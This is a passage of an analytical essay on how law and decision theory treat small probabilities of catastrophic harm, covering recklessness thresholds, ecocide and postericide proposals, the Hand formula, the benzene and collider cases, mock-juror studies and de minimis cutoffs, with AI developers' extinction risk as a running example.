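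Williams excluded "the statistical risks that surround us all in life". The risk has to come from something particular about the situation, a requirement that excludes ordinary commuting without setting a minimum probability. Someone who built a machine that might kill everyone could not rely on this exclusion, however small the chance, because the danger would come from the machine.

Williams also had a question for people who are sure of their own skill. Shimmen, who was trained in a Korean martial art, aimed a kick at a shop window to show his friends how precisely he could stop, and broke the glass. Williams would have asked him whether he would kick that hard towards his baby's head. If not, he knew there was some chance that his foot would travel too far. The question works well for C, under which any known risk can be enough. It is little use under A, because a father might refuse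 to take even a one-in-a-million chance of killing his child, so his refusal shows only that he did not think the chance was zero.

English law also differs from American law because its definition doesn't mention a gross deviation. Williams doubted that the law needed one, and thought an unjustifiable risk might be exactly the same as an unreasonable risk in negligence. In symbols, *p* × *s* only has to be larger than *b*, not much larger. In Maine or Colorado, the developer who accepted 80 million expected deaths for benefits worth 70 million lives could argue that his misjudgment was slight rather than gross. That argument wouldn't help him in England under a strict weighing.

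| Law | Minimum | Weighing | Structure | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado after *Hall* | Substantial risk, judged by likelihood and severity | Unjustifiable, and a gross deviation | B | Depends on the benefit |
| Ohio | Strong possibility that harm is likely | Unjustifiable, with "heedless indifference" | A | Probably not reckless |
| Maine | None | Gross deviation | C | Depends on the benefit |
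| D.C. draft (never in force) | Substantial risk, apparently judged by likelihood | Gross deviation | Probably A | Unclear |
| Australia (federal) | Substantial risk, undefined | Unjustifiable | A or B | Unclear |
| England after *R v G* | None | Unreasonable | C | Depends on the benefit |

### Ecocide

Drafters wrote these codes with car crashes, fires and shootings in mind. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed new crimes to cover much larger harms, and they have also had to decide how probable the harm must be.

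In 2021 an expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation drafted a definition of ecocide as a proposed crime for the International Criminal Court. A person would commit ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while knowing that the act carried a "substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated".

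A 1 percent chance of catastrophe would probably not qualify as a "substantial likelihood". In *Hall*, the court could count severity as part of a substantial *risk* because people often use "risk" for the danger as a whole, but "likelihood" means only probability. The panel's definition also separately requires that the damage be severe and either widespread or long-term, so there is little reason to count severity again when deciding whether the likelihood is substantial. On this reading, the definition is a version of A.

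The weighing of benefits is unusual because, read literally, it compares the anticipated benefits with the damage itself, without first multiplying the damage by its probability. Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of making the planet uninhabitable and would otherwise make everyone rich. The loss of the planet would clearly be excessive in relation to the money, whether the chance of it was 40 percent or 4 percent. So for the very worst harms, liability depends almost entirely on whether the likelihood is substantial, whereas under *Hall* it depends almost entirely on the benefits. The benefits don't need to be weighed if the act is already unlawful.

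A prosecutor faced with a 1 percent chance of total catastrophe could look for a lesser but more likely harm. For example, a project that might end all life might also have a 30 percent chance of ruining an ocean, and that would be enough. This would not work for a danger mainly to people, such as a disease that killed only humans, because the damage must be to the environment. The panel did count grave effects on human life when judging how severe that damage is.

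Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the International Criminal Court's founding treaty in September 2024. The court's member states have not adopted the amendment. If they can't reach a consensus, adoption would take a two-thirds majority. The amendment would bind only the members that accepted it.

### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argued that international law should recognize a crime of "postericide", which a person commits by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction or something close to it. The crime is creating the danger, so a court could act before extinction occurred.

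Whether a 1 percent chance would be enough depends on what "fit" means. If conduct is fit to cause extinction only when it makes extinction likely, 1 percent is far too low. But people also call a thing fit for a purpose when it can achieve that purpose. A revolver with one round is fit to kill, even if its other chambers are empty. The second meaning suits McKinnon's aim better, because a law that applied only when extinction was likely would offer poor protection against it.

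On that meaning, recklessness has to separate acceptable risks from criminal ones. McKinnon defines a reckless person as someone who knows that his conduct will impose an impermissible risk on others and goes ahead anyway. This definition sets no minimum probability, so postericide is closest to C, and a 1 percent chance of extinction would qualify unless something made the risk permissible. The definition doesn't settle whether very large benefits could do that. A developer who sincerely expected to cure most diseases could argue that his risk was permissible, and judges would have no numerical threshold to test that claim against.

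## How do other branches of law treat a small chance of a very large harm?

Courts also have to choose whether to require a minimum level of risk or weigh each risk in tort, the law of compensation for injuries, and in safety regulation. Neither field usually requires a guilty mind or a gross deviation, so judges have had to address the size of a risk more directly. A few have had to consider whether a physics experiment might destroy the Earth.

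### The Hand formula

A federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner of the barge *Anna C* was partly to blame for its sinking. On January 4, 1944, the barge, carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, and nobody noticed the leak.

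In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand put no figures into his formula. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, given the short January days and the wartime traffic, with tugs constantly shifting barges about. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the barge's sinking. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one economists now name after him.

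The formula is a balancing test that sets no minimum for *P*. If abandoning a project is the only adequate precaution, *B* is everything the project was expected to achieve, and the formula becomes structure C without the word "much".

Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. That is 8,200 expected deaths. At an illustrative $10 million a life, the expected loss is $82 billion, or $10 for each person on Earth. Under the formula, the developer should take any precaution that removes the risk for less than $82 billion or halves it for less than $41 billion.

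The $82 billion covers only the deaths of people now alive. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it treats the death of everybody at once as 8.2 billion times as bad as one death. In *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article about particle colliders, Johnson (2009) tried pricing every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. With a constant population of six billion, the total came to $3.87 septillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing that is an expected loss of nearly $4 quintillion, more than any precaution could cost.

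Courts have no experience with such losses. A negligence suit normally starts after an injury, with an injured plaintiff and a defendant who can pay at least part of the damages. At $10 million a life, damages for extinction would be $82 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output, and nobody would be left to collect them. Johnson points out that American common law awards no damages for death itself. Statutes let relatives recover for some of their losses, but extinction would leave no relatives. If a judge set *L* equal to the damages a court would award, a quick and painless extinction might count as no loss.

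### A cricket ball and an oil spill

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords decided that a cricket club had not been negligent when a ball hit out of its ground struck Miss Stone outside her house, almost 100 yards away. Witness evidence established that balls had been hit out of the ground about six times in 38 years. Lord Porter wrote that a remote possibility of injury was not enough for negligence, and that the injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable man to anticipate it.

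Lord Reid asked whether the risk was substantial. He considered the chance that a ball would hit someone and how serious the injury was likely to be, but he refused to consider the difficulty of preventing it. He thought that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

Under Reid's test, the court decides whether the risk exceeds a threshold and does no weighing after that. The club need not spend anything on a higher fence if the risk is below the threshold, but the value of cricket is no excuse if the risk is above it. A developer might do worse under this test than under any of the structures described so far. If the seriousness of extinction made a small chance of it substantial, he could not defend himself by pointing to the diseases he hoped to cure.

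Fifteen years later, Reid gave the Privy Council's judgment in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*. Engineers on a ship in Sydney Harbour had carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf and caught fire, damaging two other ships. The trial judge found that a ship's engineer would have thought such a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. Reid still held the ship's operator liable. He wrote that a reasonable person would ignore even a risk this small only for "some valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offense and a waste of money, and stopping it would have cost nothing.

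In Hand's terms, *B* was zero, so any expected loss was enough for negligence. Alexander's man with the one-in-a-million roulette machine would also be liable under this reasoning, because he has no valid reason to use it on anyone. A developer with a promising cure might have a valid reason for imposing a risk.

Reid did not think his two opinions conflicted. He explained *Bolton* as a case in which a reasonable person could properly neglect a small risk, and he doubted that the club would have won if its activity had been unlawful. One way to reconcile the opinions is that people may weigh a small risk against the cost of removing it, but may not create a substantial risk, however much it would cost to avoid. This is almost the reverse of structure A, under which people need no justification for a risk below the minimum and have to weigh only the risks above it.

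Later English judges have considered possible precautions, which Reid excluded from the question in 1951. In a 2020 case about an accident beside a cricket pitch in a London park, the High Court held that the local council had no duty to warn people on the path that a match with a hard ball was under way. According to *Liability for Accident in Public Park* (Goudie, 2020), a court has to consider how serious an accident might be, how likely it is and what could be done to prevent it.

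### How significant is a significant risk?

Benzene is in gasoline and many solvents, and it causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut its limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA presumed that a cancer-causing substance was dangerous at any level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. During oral argument in the case that followed, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result" (*Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*).

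The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens wrote that a safe workplace does not have to be free of risk, in an opinion that only three other justices joined even in part. Before regulating, OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" that a change in practices could reduce. Stevens wrote that this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor was.

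A one-in-a-million chance of extinction falls between the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-thousand risks in the examples, so they don't settle whether it is significant. The examples also concern the danger to one person, regardless of how many people face it. If 230 million Americans each took five drinks of water a day, and each drink had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the drinker, about 420 of them would die every year. If risk is judged by the danger to each person, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is no more significant than a one-in-a-million chance of killing one worker.

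Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". The probability that a significant risk exists is separate from the size of that risk, and the difference can decide a case. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred, and otherwise it is zero. The overall chance is one in 500, twice the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. But the agency could not show that a significant risk was more likely than not, because it thinks the technology is probably harmless.

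The other US Supreme Court justices disagreed about what should happen when nobody can estimate the harm. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accepted OSHA's finding that the new limit would save lives, though nobody could calculate even roughly how many. He thought the statute required OSHA to protect workers anyway. Justice Powell, who joined much of Stevens's opinion, would also have required a rule's costs to be reasonable in relation to its benefits. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had to decide whether officials should balance lives against industrial resources, and that it had avoided the decision.

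The following year, in a case about cotton dust, the Court rejected Powell's approach. Once OSHA finds a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible, without weighing the benefits against the cost. American workplace law therefore sets a threshold and requires very little balancing above it, a little like Lord Reid's test for cricket. In 1987, after estimating the risk, OSHA again adopted the benzene limit of one part per million.

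### Suing to save the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider, which the European physics laboratory CERN built near Geneva, smashes subatomic particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, a few critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet" that would convert it into exotic matter. Physicists working on colliders had published very low estimates of these dangers. Opponents brought cases in at least three countries and at the European Court of Human Rights.

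A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland, according to Johnson. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. In Germany, a plaintiff wanted the government to use its membership of CERN to prevent the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court turned the plaintiff down in 2010, holding that even someone who fears the destruction of the Earth must explain coherently how the experiments could cause it.

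In the American case, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the Department of Energy and others in Hawaii in March 2008. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". Because the act requires only a study, it could not have stopped the collider permanently. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009) suggested that the plaintiffs really wanted to halt the project until someone satisfied them that it was safe.

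In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed a lawsuit over CERN's collider without deciding whether the machine was dangerous. She held that U.S. involvement was not a major federal action because the United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that policy disagreements should be pursued through the political process.

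When Wagner appealed, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed a brief for a group of physicists, including two Nobel Prize winners. It argued that his claim was purely speculative and that he had alleged no "particularized injury", meaning harm to him in particular. The second argument is awkward because Wagner's claim was about the end of the world, which would harm him as much as anyone.

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found that Wagner had no standing, or right to bring the case, because he had shown only a "speculative fear" and not the required "credible threat of harm". He would have lacked standing even with a credible threat, because the American government did not control CERN and an environmental study would not have prevented the planet's destruction. The ruling was unpublished and set no precedent.

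### How could a judge decide?

Johnson thinks American courts have the power to stop a dangerous project before it hurts anyone. His best example is a 1946 Kentucky case in which a railroad tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of rock that held up a mountainside. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would kill people only if it happened to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed him, saying it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also prohibit running the trains, since they too carry some risk of killing people.

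An American judge can also halt a project temporarily if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a refusal than the defendant would from a delay. When the alleged harm is the loss of the Earth, Johnson has no doubt that the second condition is met, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious.

Johnson didn't think the Hand formula could answer that. Judge Richard Posner had applied a similar calculation to an older collider on Long Island. Posner estimated $2.1 billion in benefits and $1.7 billion in costs over ten years, with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. He valued the harm of extinction at $500 trillion after discounting, which made the expected loss from extinction $500 million and gave the project a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the value for extinction to $180 trillion, figures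 he thought were just as defensible. With those changes, the project had a net gain of $1.1 billion.

Posner started from a value of $50,000 per life, although economists' studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggested about $5 million. He conjectured that people demand disproportionately little to bear extremely small risks. At Posner's figure, the $82 billion in the earlier example would shrink to $410 million. Johnson replied that a death is just as bad when it was improbable. This is a good objection, but it also weakens the $5 million figure, since workers might demand far more than the $2.5 million it implies to face an even chance of death.

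Still, Johnson's example shows only that the formula is unreliable when the expected loss and the benefits are close. If the collider had a 1 percent chance of destroying the Earth, the expected loss would be $5 trillion at Posner's price for extinction and $1.8 trillion at Johnson's. Benefits of a few billion dollars could not justify an expected loss of either size.

A judge who cannot check the physics, Johnson suggests, can still ask how likely the physicists are to be wrong. He would have the judge consider four sources of error:

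- The underlying theory may be new or changing quickly.
- The scientists may have made mistakes in their data or calculations.
- They may be prone to groupthink or wishful thinking.
- Their jobs or ambitions may depend on the answer.

CERN looked vulnerable on several of these points. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but by 2001 theorists thought CERN's new collider might. The next argument was that any black holes would evaporate, but a respected physicist questioned the theory behind it. CERN then based its case on a 2008 paper about the survival of dense stars. Everyone who wrote that paper or the main safety report that relied on it had ties to CERN.

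This evidence is a reason to trust the assurances less, but it does little to show that the collider was dangerous. A biased scientist with a new theory can be right, and many ambitious experiments involve new theories and scientists who want to run them. A judge who treated such weaknesses as enough for an injunction would let opponents stop almost any research that was hard to understand. Johnson saw this problem, and though he thought the questions deserved a hearing, he did not say the collider should be stopped.

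### What makes a harm "speculative"?

Courts often dismiss a feared harm as speculative, which is not the same as finding it very unlikely. If the odds of the one-in-a-million roulette machine are known exactly, the harm is improbable but not speculative. A danger can also be quite likely even when people have no solid basis for estimating it.

In the collider appeal, the judges used the word mainly about evidence. They gave no probability and did not say how low one would have to be. They found that Wagner had alleged, at most, "potential adverse consequences", which was too little to establish a credible threat. The German court's demand for a coherent explanation was also about evidence. Stevens likewise objected that OSHA had relied on assumptions about low doses of benzene, although he said the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty.

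Courts also rejected the collider cases because of limits on their own role. Gillmor thought Congress had not meant her to settle a scientific dispute, and neither American court could give orders to CERN. Those reasons would have applied even if the chance of disaster had been one in six.

An AI developer therefore cannot cite the collider rulings as authority that a small chance of extinction is insubstantial. In a recklessness case, the developer's own estimate would matter more than it did in Wagner's suit, because jurors judge the risk as the defendant saw it. A developer who privately put the chance of extinction at 10 percent would have difficulty arguing that the danger was too speculative to count, even if nobody else could show that the estimate was right.

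## How do jurors and the public judge small risks taken for large benefits?

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that many people object when a company does the kind of weighing that a balancing test requires.

### Jurors and the price of a life

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and six people had suffered severe burns. According to *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), the plaintiffs relied heavily on a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing every fuel fire was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have removed the danger for $8.59. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told Reuters.

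In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors would also punish a company that did the calculation responsibly. He had 489 jury-eligible people read about a car accident. The manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the electrical system, at a cost of $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in all. Those figures imply 100,000 vehicles, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a death. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000, and the company had since fixed the design. After reading standard instructions on punitive damages, participants said whether they would award any and how much.

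Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided against the safer design. Viscusi tested two more accounts in a follow-up study with 206 people.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
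| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: an analysis, with an explanation of why such analyses are useful | 76% | $1 million |

The company tested that placed the highest value on a life, $3 million, faced the largest median award, even though that figure came from the federal auto safety regulator. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the figure as a starting point that their own award had to exceed.

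Some of the other differences are easier to defend. The company that did no analysis thought there might be some risk but "did not believe it would be significant", which a company that had calculated ten deaths could not say. The Model Penal Code makes a similar distinction between negligence and recklessness, so jurors had a legal reason to treat the second company more harshly. Jurors in an earlier Georgia case against General Motors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". But knowledge cannot explain why the median award was $3.5 million when the company valued a life at $800,000 and $10 million when it valued a life at $3 million, because both companies knew equally well that people would die.

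The jurors may also have been right about the car. At $3 million a life, preventing ten deaths is worth $30 million, which is less than the $40 million cost. But Viscusi puts the typical estimate in the economic literature of the time at about $7 million. At that value, the ten lives were worth $70 million and the company should have changed the design. The Malibu decision fails by a wider margin, since Viscusi calculates that fire prevention was worth $77 per car, about nine times the cost of moving the tank. Both companies made the wrong decision by the economists' method, so we can't infer from the results how jurors would treat a company that used the method correctly and still left a small risk in place.

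Viscusi attributes the jurors' hostility partly to hindsight. After an accident, jurors may compare a cheap part with the life of an identifiable victim and forget how unlikely the accident was. The psychologist MacCoun replied, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, that all the participants knew about the accident, whichever account they read. Hindsight bias usually means overestimating how predictable an outcome was, and Viscusi had no evidence that participants who read about a risk analysis thought the accident more probable. MacCoun thought the results might instead reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice.

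The last row of the table gives some support to that view. Those participants learned that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that the company had chosen other design changes that "might save more lives at less cost". They were less inclined than other participants to punish the company, which could argue that its choices saved lives as well as risking them, though three-quarters of them still wanted to. An AI developer who hopes to cure diseases would make the same kind of argument, and would probably do better with it than by citing profits.

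Extinction would be an extreme case of a low-probability, large-loss risk. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, another study of almost 500 jury-eligible people, found that mock jurors made especially large errors when applying negligence rules to such risks. State judges made fewer errors and were less inclined to think that a risk should be zero. Jury instructions may not help much, since Viscusi (2002) reported in *Punitive Damages* that mock jurors would not or could not follow model instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards.

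Whether judges are better than jurors at avoiding hindsight bias is disputed. Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie had earlier argued that they are, in a study that Exxon helped to fund. Lempert criticized that work in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. MacCoun reports that Lempert found roughly equal bias in the two groups after allowing for differences in how they were tested. The experiments also tested people individually, whereas real jurors deliberate, and MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less susceptible to hindsight bias than individuals.

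### Telling recklessness from its neighbors

In a criminal trial, jurors may have to decide whether a defendant acted recklessly or knowingly, and their answer can greatly affect the sentence. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen and colleagues, 2011) reports that a knowing killing in Colorado then normally carried 16 to 48 years in prison. A reckless one carried two to six years, and the judge could choose probation instead.

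Shen and colleagues wrote thirty short stories about a man named John whose actions cause harm or could have caused it. Each story had five versions that differed only in John's state of mind. In one story, he drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he knows there is a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks, but he leaves them there because he wants to start his carpentry. Each participant read only one version of each story, so nobody could compare John's different states of mind within the same story.

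In one experiment, 201 people matched the stories to definitions based on Colorado's jury instructions. They correctly identified blameless conduct 88 percent of the time and purposeful conduct 78 percent of the time, but knowing conduct only 50 percent, negligent conduct 48 percent and reckless conduct 40 percent. Random guessing would have been right about 20 percent of the time. Nine criminal law professors who sorted the same stories were right 84 percent of the time.

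Other participants rated how much John deserved to be punished on a scale from 0 to 9. When they were given no definitions, they rated purposeful harm highest and negligence lower than recklessness or knowledge. But their ratings for knowing and reckless conduct differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six they rated reckless conduct higher. Giving people the definitions made little difference.

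We can conclude little about small risks from these results. The stories signaled recklessness with phrases such as "very likely", "could easily happen" and "a good chance", which Shen and colleagues concede a reader could take to mean more likely than not. John's reasons were also ordinary, such as wanting to get on with his carpentry. He never took a remote chance of disaster for a great benefit, so the experiments did not test how people weigh risk against benefit, the weighing that separates a surgeon from a man playing with a revolver.

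Shen and colleagues suggest that jurors might separate recklessness from knowledge more easily if the definition of recklessness replaced "substantial" with a word like "palpable" or "evident". Although they do not discuss it, this change would also move the Code toward Simons's proposal to drop "substantial" altogether, because a one-in-a-million chance of death can be evident to the person who creates it.

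Later research suggests that the wording of the definitions caused some of the trouble. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther and colleagues (2014) tested how sensitive jurors are to that wording. One of their concerns was the phrase "consciously disregards", which the earlier experiments had used only to define recklessness, because a person who acts knowingly also disregards a risk, and a bigger one. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) reported six further studies in which jury-eligible Americans could apply the Code's categories largely as intended, with little or no training. Those studies dealt with what a person knew about facts, which is a simpler matter than how likely he thought a future harm was. In *Modeling guilty minds*, 212 participants had to infer a character's state of mind, and they treated knowledge as categorically distinct from recklessness.

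### Putting a number on "substantial"

Even a juror who can identify recklessness may not have a consistent idea of how large a "substantial" risk is. *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, a 2012 paper by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, comes closer to that question because its experiment used numbers. The experiment described an employer whose worker was injured, and varied the chance of injury that the employer foresaw from 3 percent to 100 percent. When the chance was 3 percent, 35 percent of the people who read a version in which the employer was reckless still said the employer had acted intentionally.

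About a third of the readers chose "intentionally", the law's harshest label, for a 3 percent risk, which would fall below Simons's illustrative 5 percent minimum. That answer is legally wrong, but these readers would presumably not have acquitted the employer of recklessness because the risk was too low. The question was about intention, though, and some people may have chosen "intentionally" only to express disapproval.

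Witnesses often describe risks in words, which people interpret very differently. Some take "unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance and others a 50 percent chance. In *Communicating environmental risks* (2011), the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse, which is known as the severity effect. One possible reason is that underestimating the chance of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it.

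Suppose an expert testifies that there was "a slight chance" of harm. A juror might take that to mean 4 percent if the harm is a broken window and 6 percent if it is a death. (These figures are invented.) Under structure A with a 5 percent minimum, severity should not affect whether a risk is substantial, but this juror would find the risk substantial only if the harm is a death. Under *Hall*, severity should count, but a juror who has already let it raise his estimate from 4 to 6 percent gives the death one and a half times its proper weight.

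For extinction, an opposing tendency could weaken the effect. People tend to read a phrase like "a slight chance" as a lower number when the event is rare, and human extinction has never happened. A court could avoid much of the problem by requiring experts to give numbers where they have them, but jurors would still have to decide whether 1 percent is "substantial".

### Which risks would people accept?

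Shoppers make a similar judgment when they choose between a cheaper product and a safer one. In a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency that Viscusi describes, researchers told hundreds of consumers that manufacturers had reformulated some household chemicals. The consumers would pay an extra $1.04 a bottle for an insecticide that reduced the risk of poisoning by five in 10,000. When asked what discount they would want for an insecticide that *increased* the risk by the same amount, almost all of them refused to buy it at any price.

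The researchers worried that people would abandon the survey, so they cut the increase in risk to one in 10,000. Even then, 77 percent refused it. The rest wanted $2.86 off the price, or about $28,600 for each additional expected injury, whereas consumers would pay about $2,100 to prevent one.

If people judge AI in the same way, their answers will depend heavily on how a survey describes the choice. Researchers could ask people whether they would accept a new 1 percent chance of extinction in return for a cure for cancer. Or they could tell people that the 1 percent chance already exists and ask whether they would give up the cure to remove it. The outcomes are the same, but the insecticide study suggests that many more people would reject the risk in the first version. Asking only whether people are worried about AI would reveal even less about how they judge the trade, because a cancer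 patient might be very worried and still want the cure.

Viscusi is unsure how much weight to give this asymmetry. He sees no reason for policy to follow people who refuse because they exaggerate small increases in risk, but he allows that losing safety one already had may be a real additional loss. He also notes that people who especially value safety can avoid dangerous jobs and buy safer cars, but they cannot choose the risks that others impose on them. This matters to any claim that the public has consented to a risk of extinction, because even if most people agreed, those who refused would face the same chance of dying.

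Calling the mock jurors' verdicts errors raises a similar difficulty. Viscusi measures them against a standard close to the Hand formula. A juror who thinks a manufacturer should never trade a customer's life for money rejects that standard, but may have understood the figures. Shen and colleagues warn that a finding about how people judge does not settle what the law should be. Their experiments could show a legislature that jurors will misapply a definition, but the legislature would need an argument about which risks are wrong to take before deciding whether the jurors or the definition should change.

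## Can a probability be too small to count?

A minimum probability for recklessness would be easier to defend if some chances were so small that a sensible person could ignore them whatever was at stake. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that idea early in the eighteenth century, and several philosophers have recently revived it. They wanted to avoid paying absurd prices for tiny chances of enormous prizes, and were not thinking about crime.

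### The mugger and the coin game

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because believers might win eternal happiness. Hájek and Jackson examine his wager as an argument about expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value to the person choosing, multiplied by its probability. If heaven has infinite utility, multiplying it by a probability of one in a hundred or one in a trillion gives the same infinite result, and no finite disadvantage of believing can outweigh it.

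Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom published in 2009, involves only finite payoffs. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses a version in which a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Suppose Pascal's credence that the stranger will deliver is one in ten quadrillion. The expected gain is then 100 happy days, which is well worth ten livres. If Pascal lowers his credence by a factor of a thousand, the stranger can offer a million times as many days. Some philosophers reply that Pascal's credence should fall faster than the offer rises. That may be the right way to treat muggers, but it doesn't help when the odds are known.

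The St. Petersburg game, which Bernoulli devised in 1713, is a well-known case of small probabilities attached to large payoffs. In the modern version, the player flips a fair coin until it lands on heads. He wins $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are 1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + …, or $1 + $1 + $1 + …, which grows without limit. Someone who maximized expected winnings would pay any finite price to play, although the chance of winning more than $20 is only one in sixteen. Bernoulli thought nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins.

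Bernoulli's cousin Daniel pointed out that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, which makes the game's expected utility finite. But the expected utility is infinite again if the prizes are something like lives saved, where each additional one matters as much as the last.

### Proposed cutoffs

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution was to treat very small probabilities as zero. This is the de minimis principle. It lets Pascal keep his ten livres, and it gives the coin game an ordinary price, because each prize the player still counts adds only about $1.

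The naturalist Buffon set the cutoff for ignoring a probability at one in 10,000. According to Hey and colleagues (2010), he chose it because a 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying on any given day and doesn't fear it. The mathematician Condorcet used a similar argument to reach one in 144,768. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities, because otherwise they will probably end up poor and close to death after gambling on long shots.

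| Proposed by | Cutoff | Reason for the figure | Price of the coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day | About $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 | About $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of about fifty tails in a row | About $50 |

Another philosopher, Nicholas J. J. Smith, argued in 2014 that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to, and that the cutoff may differ from one situation to another. Monton thinks each person can choose their own cutoff, within reason. Kosonen finds a subjective cutoff more plausible for someone's own preferences than for ethics. This matters when the risk falls on other people, because whoever chose the highest cutoff would be free to impose the largest risks.

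Regulators use cutoffs too. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, US agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency frequently use a cutoff of one in a million over a 70-year lifetime. An agency can't investigate everything, so it makes sense to skip risks whose *expected* harm is too small to justify the effort. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which is not a small expected harm.

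Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives that figure great weight. But he declines to call such a risk forbidden based on the calculation alone, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss closely resembles Pascal's wager.

### Splitting a risk

Anyone who ignores improbable outcomes has to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose a machine has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and an engineer lists 200 equally likely ways it could happen. Each has a probability of one in 20,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff, so if each counts as a separate outcome, the whole 1 percent risk is ignored. Similarly, someone who is sure to die within a year will die in one of 525,600 minutes. If each minute is equally likely, the chance of dying in any particular one is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020),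 in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object that following the principle can mean ignoring even "the sure death of a person".

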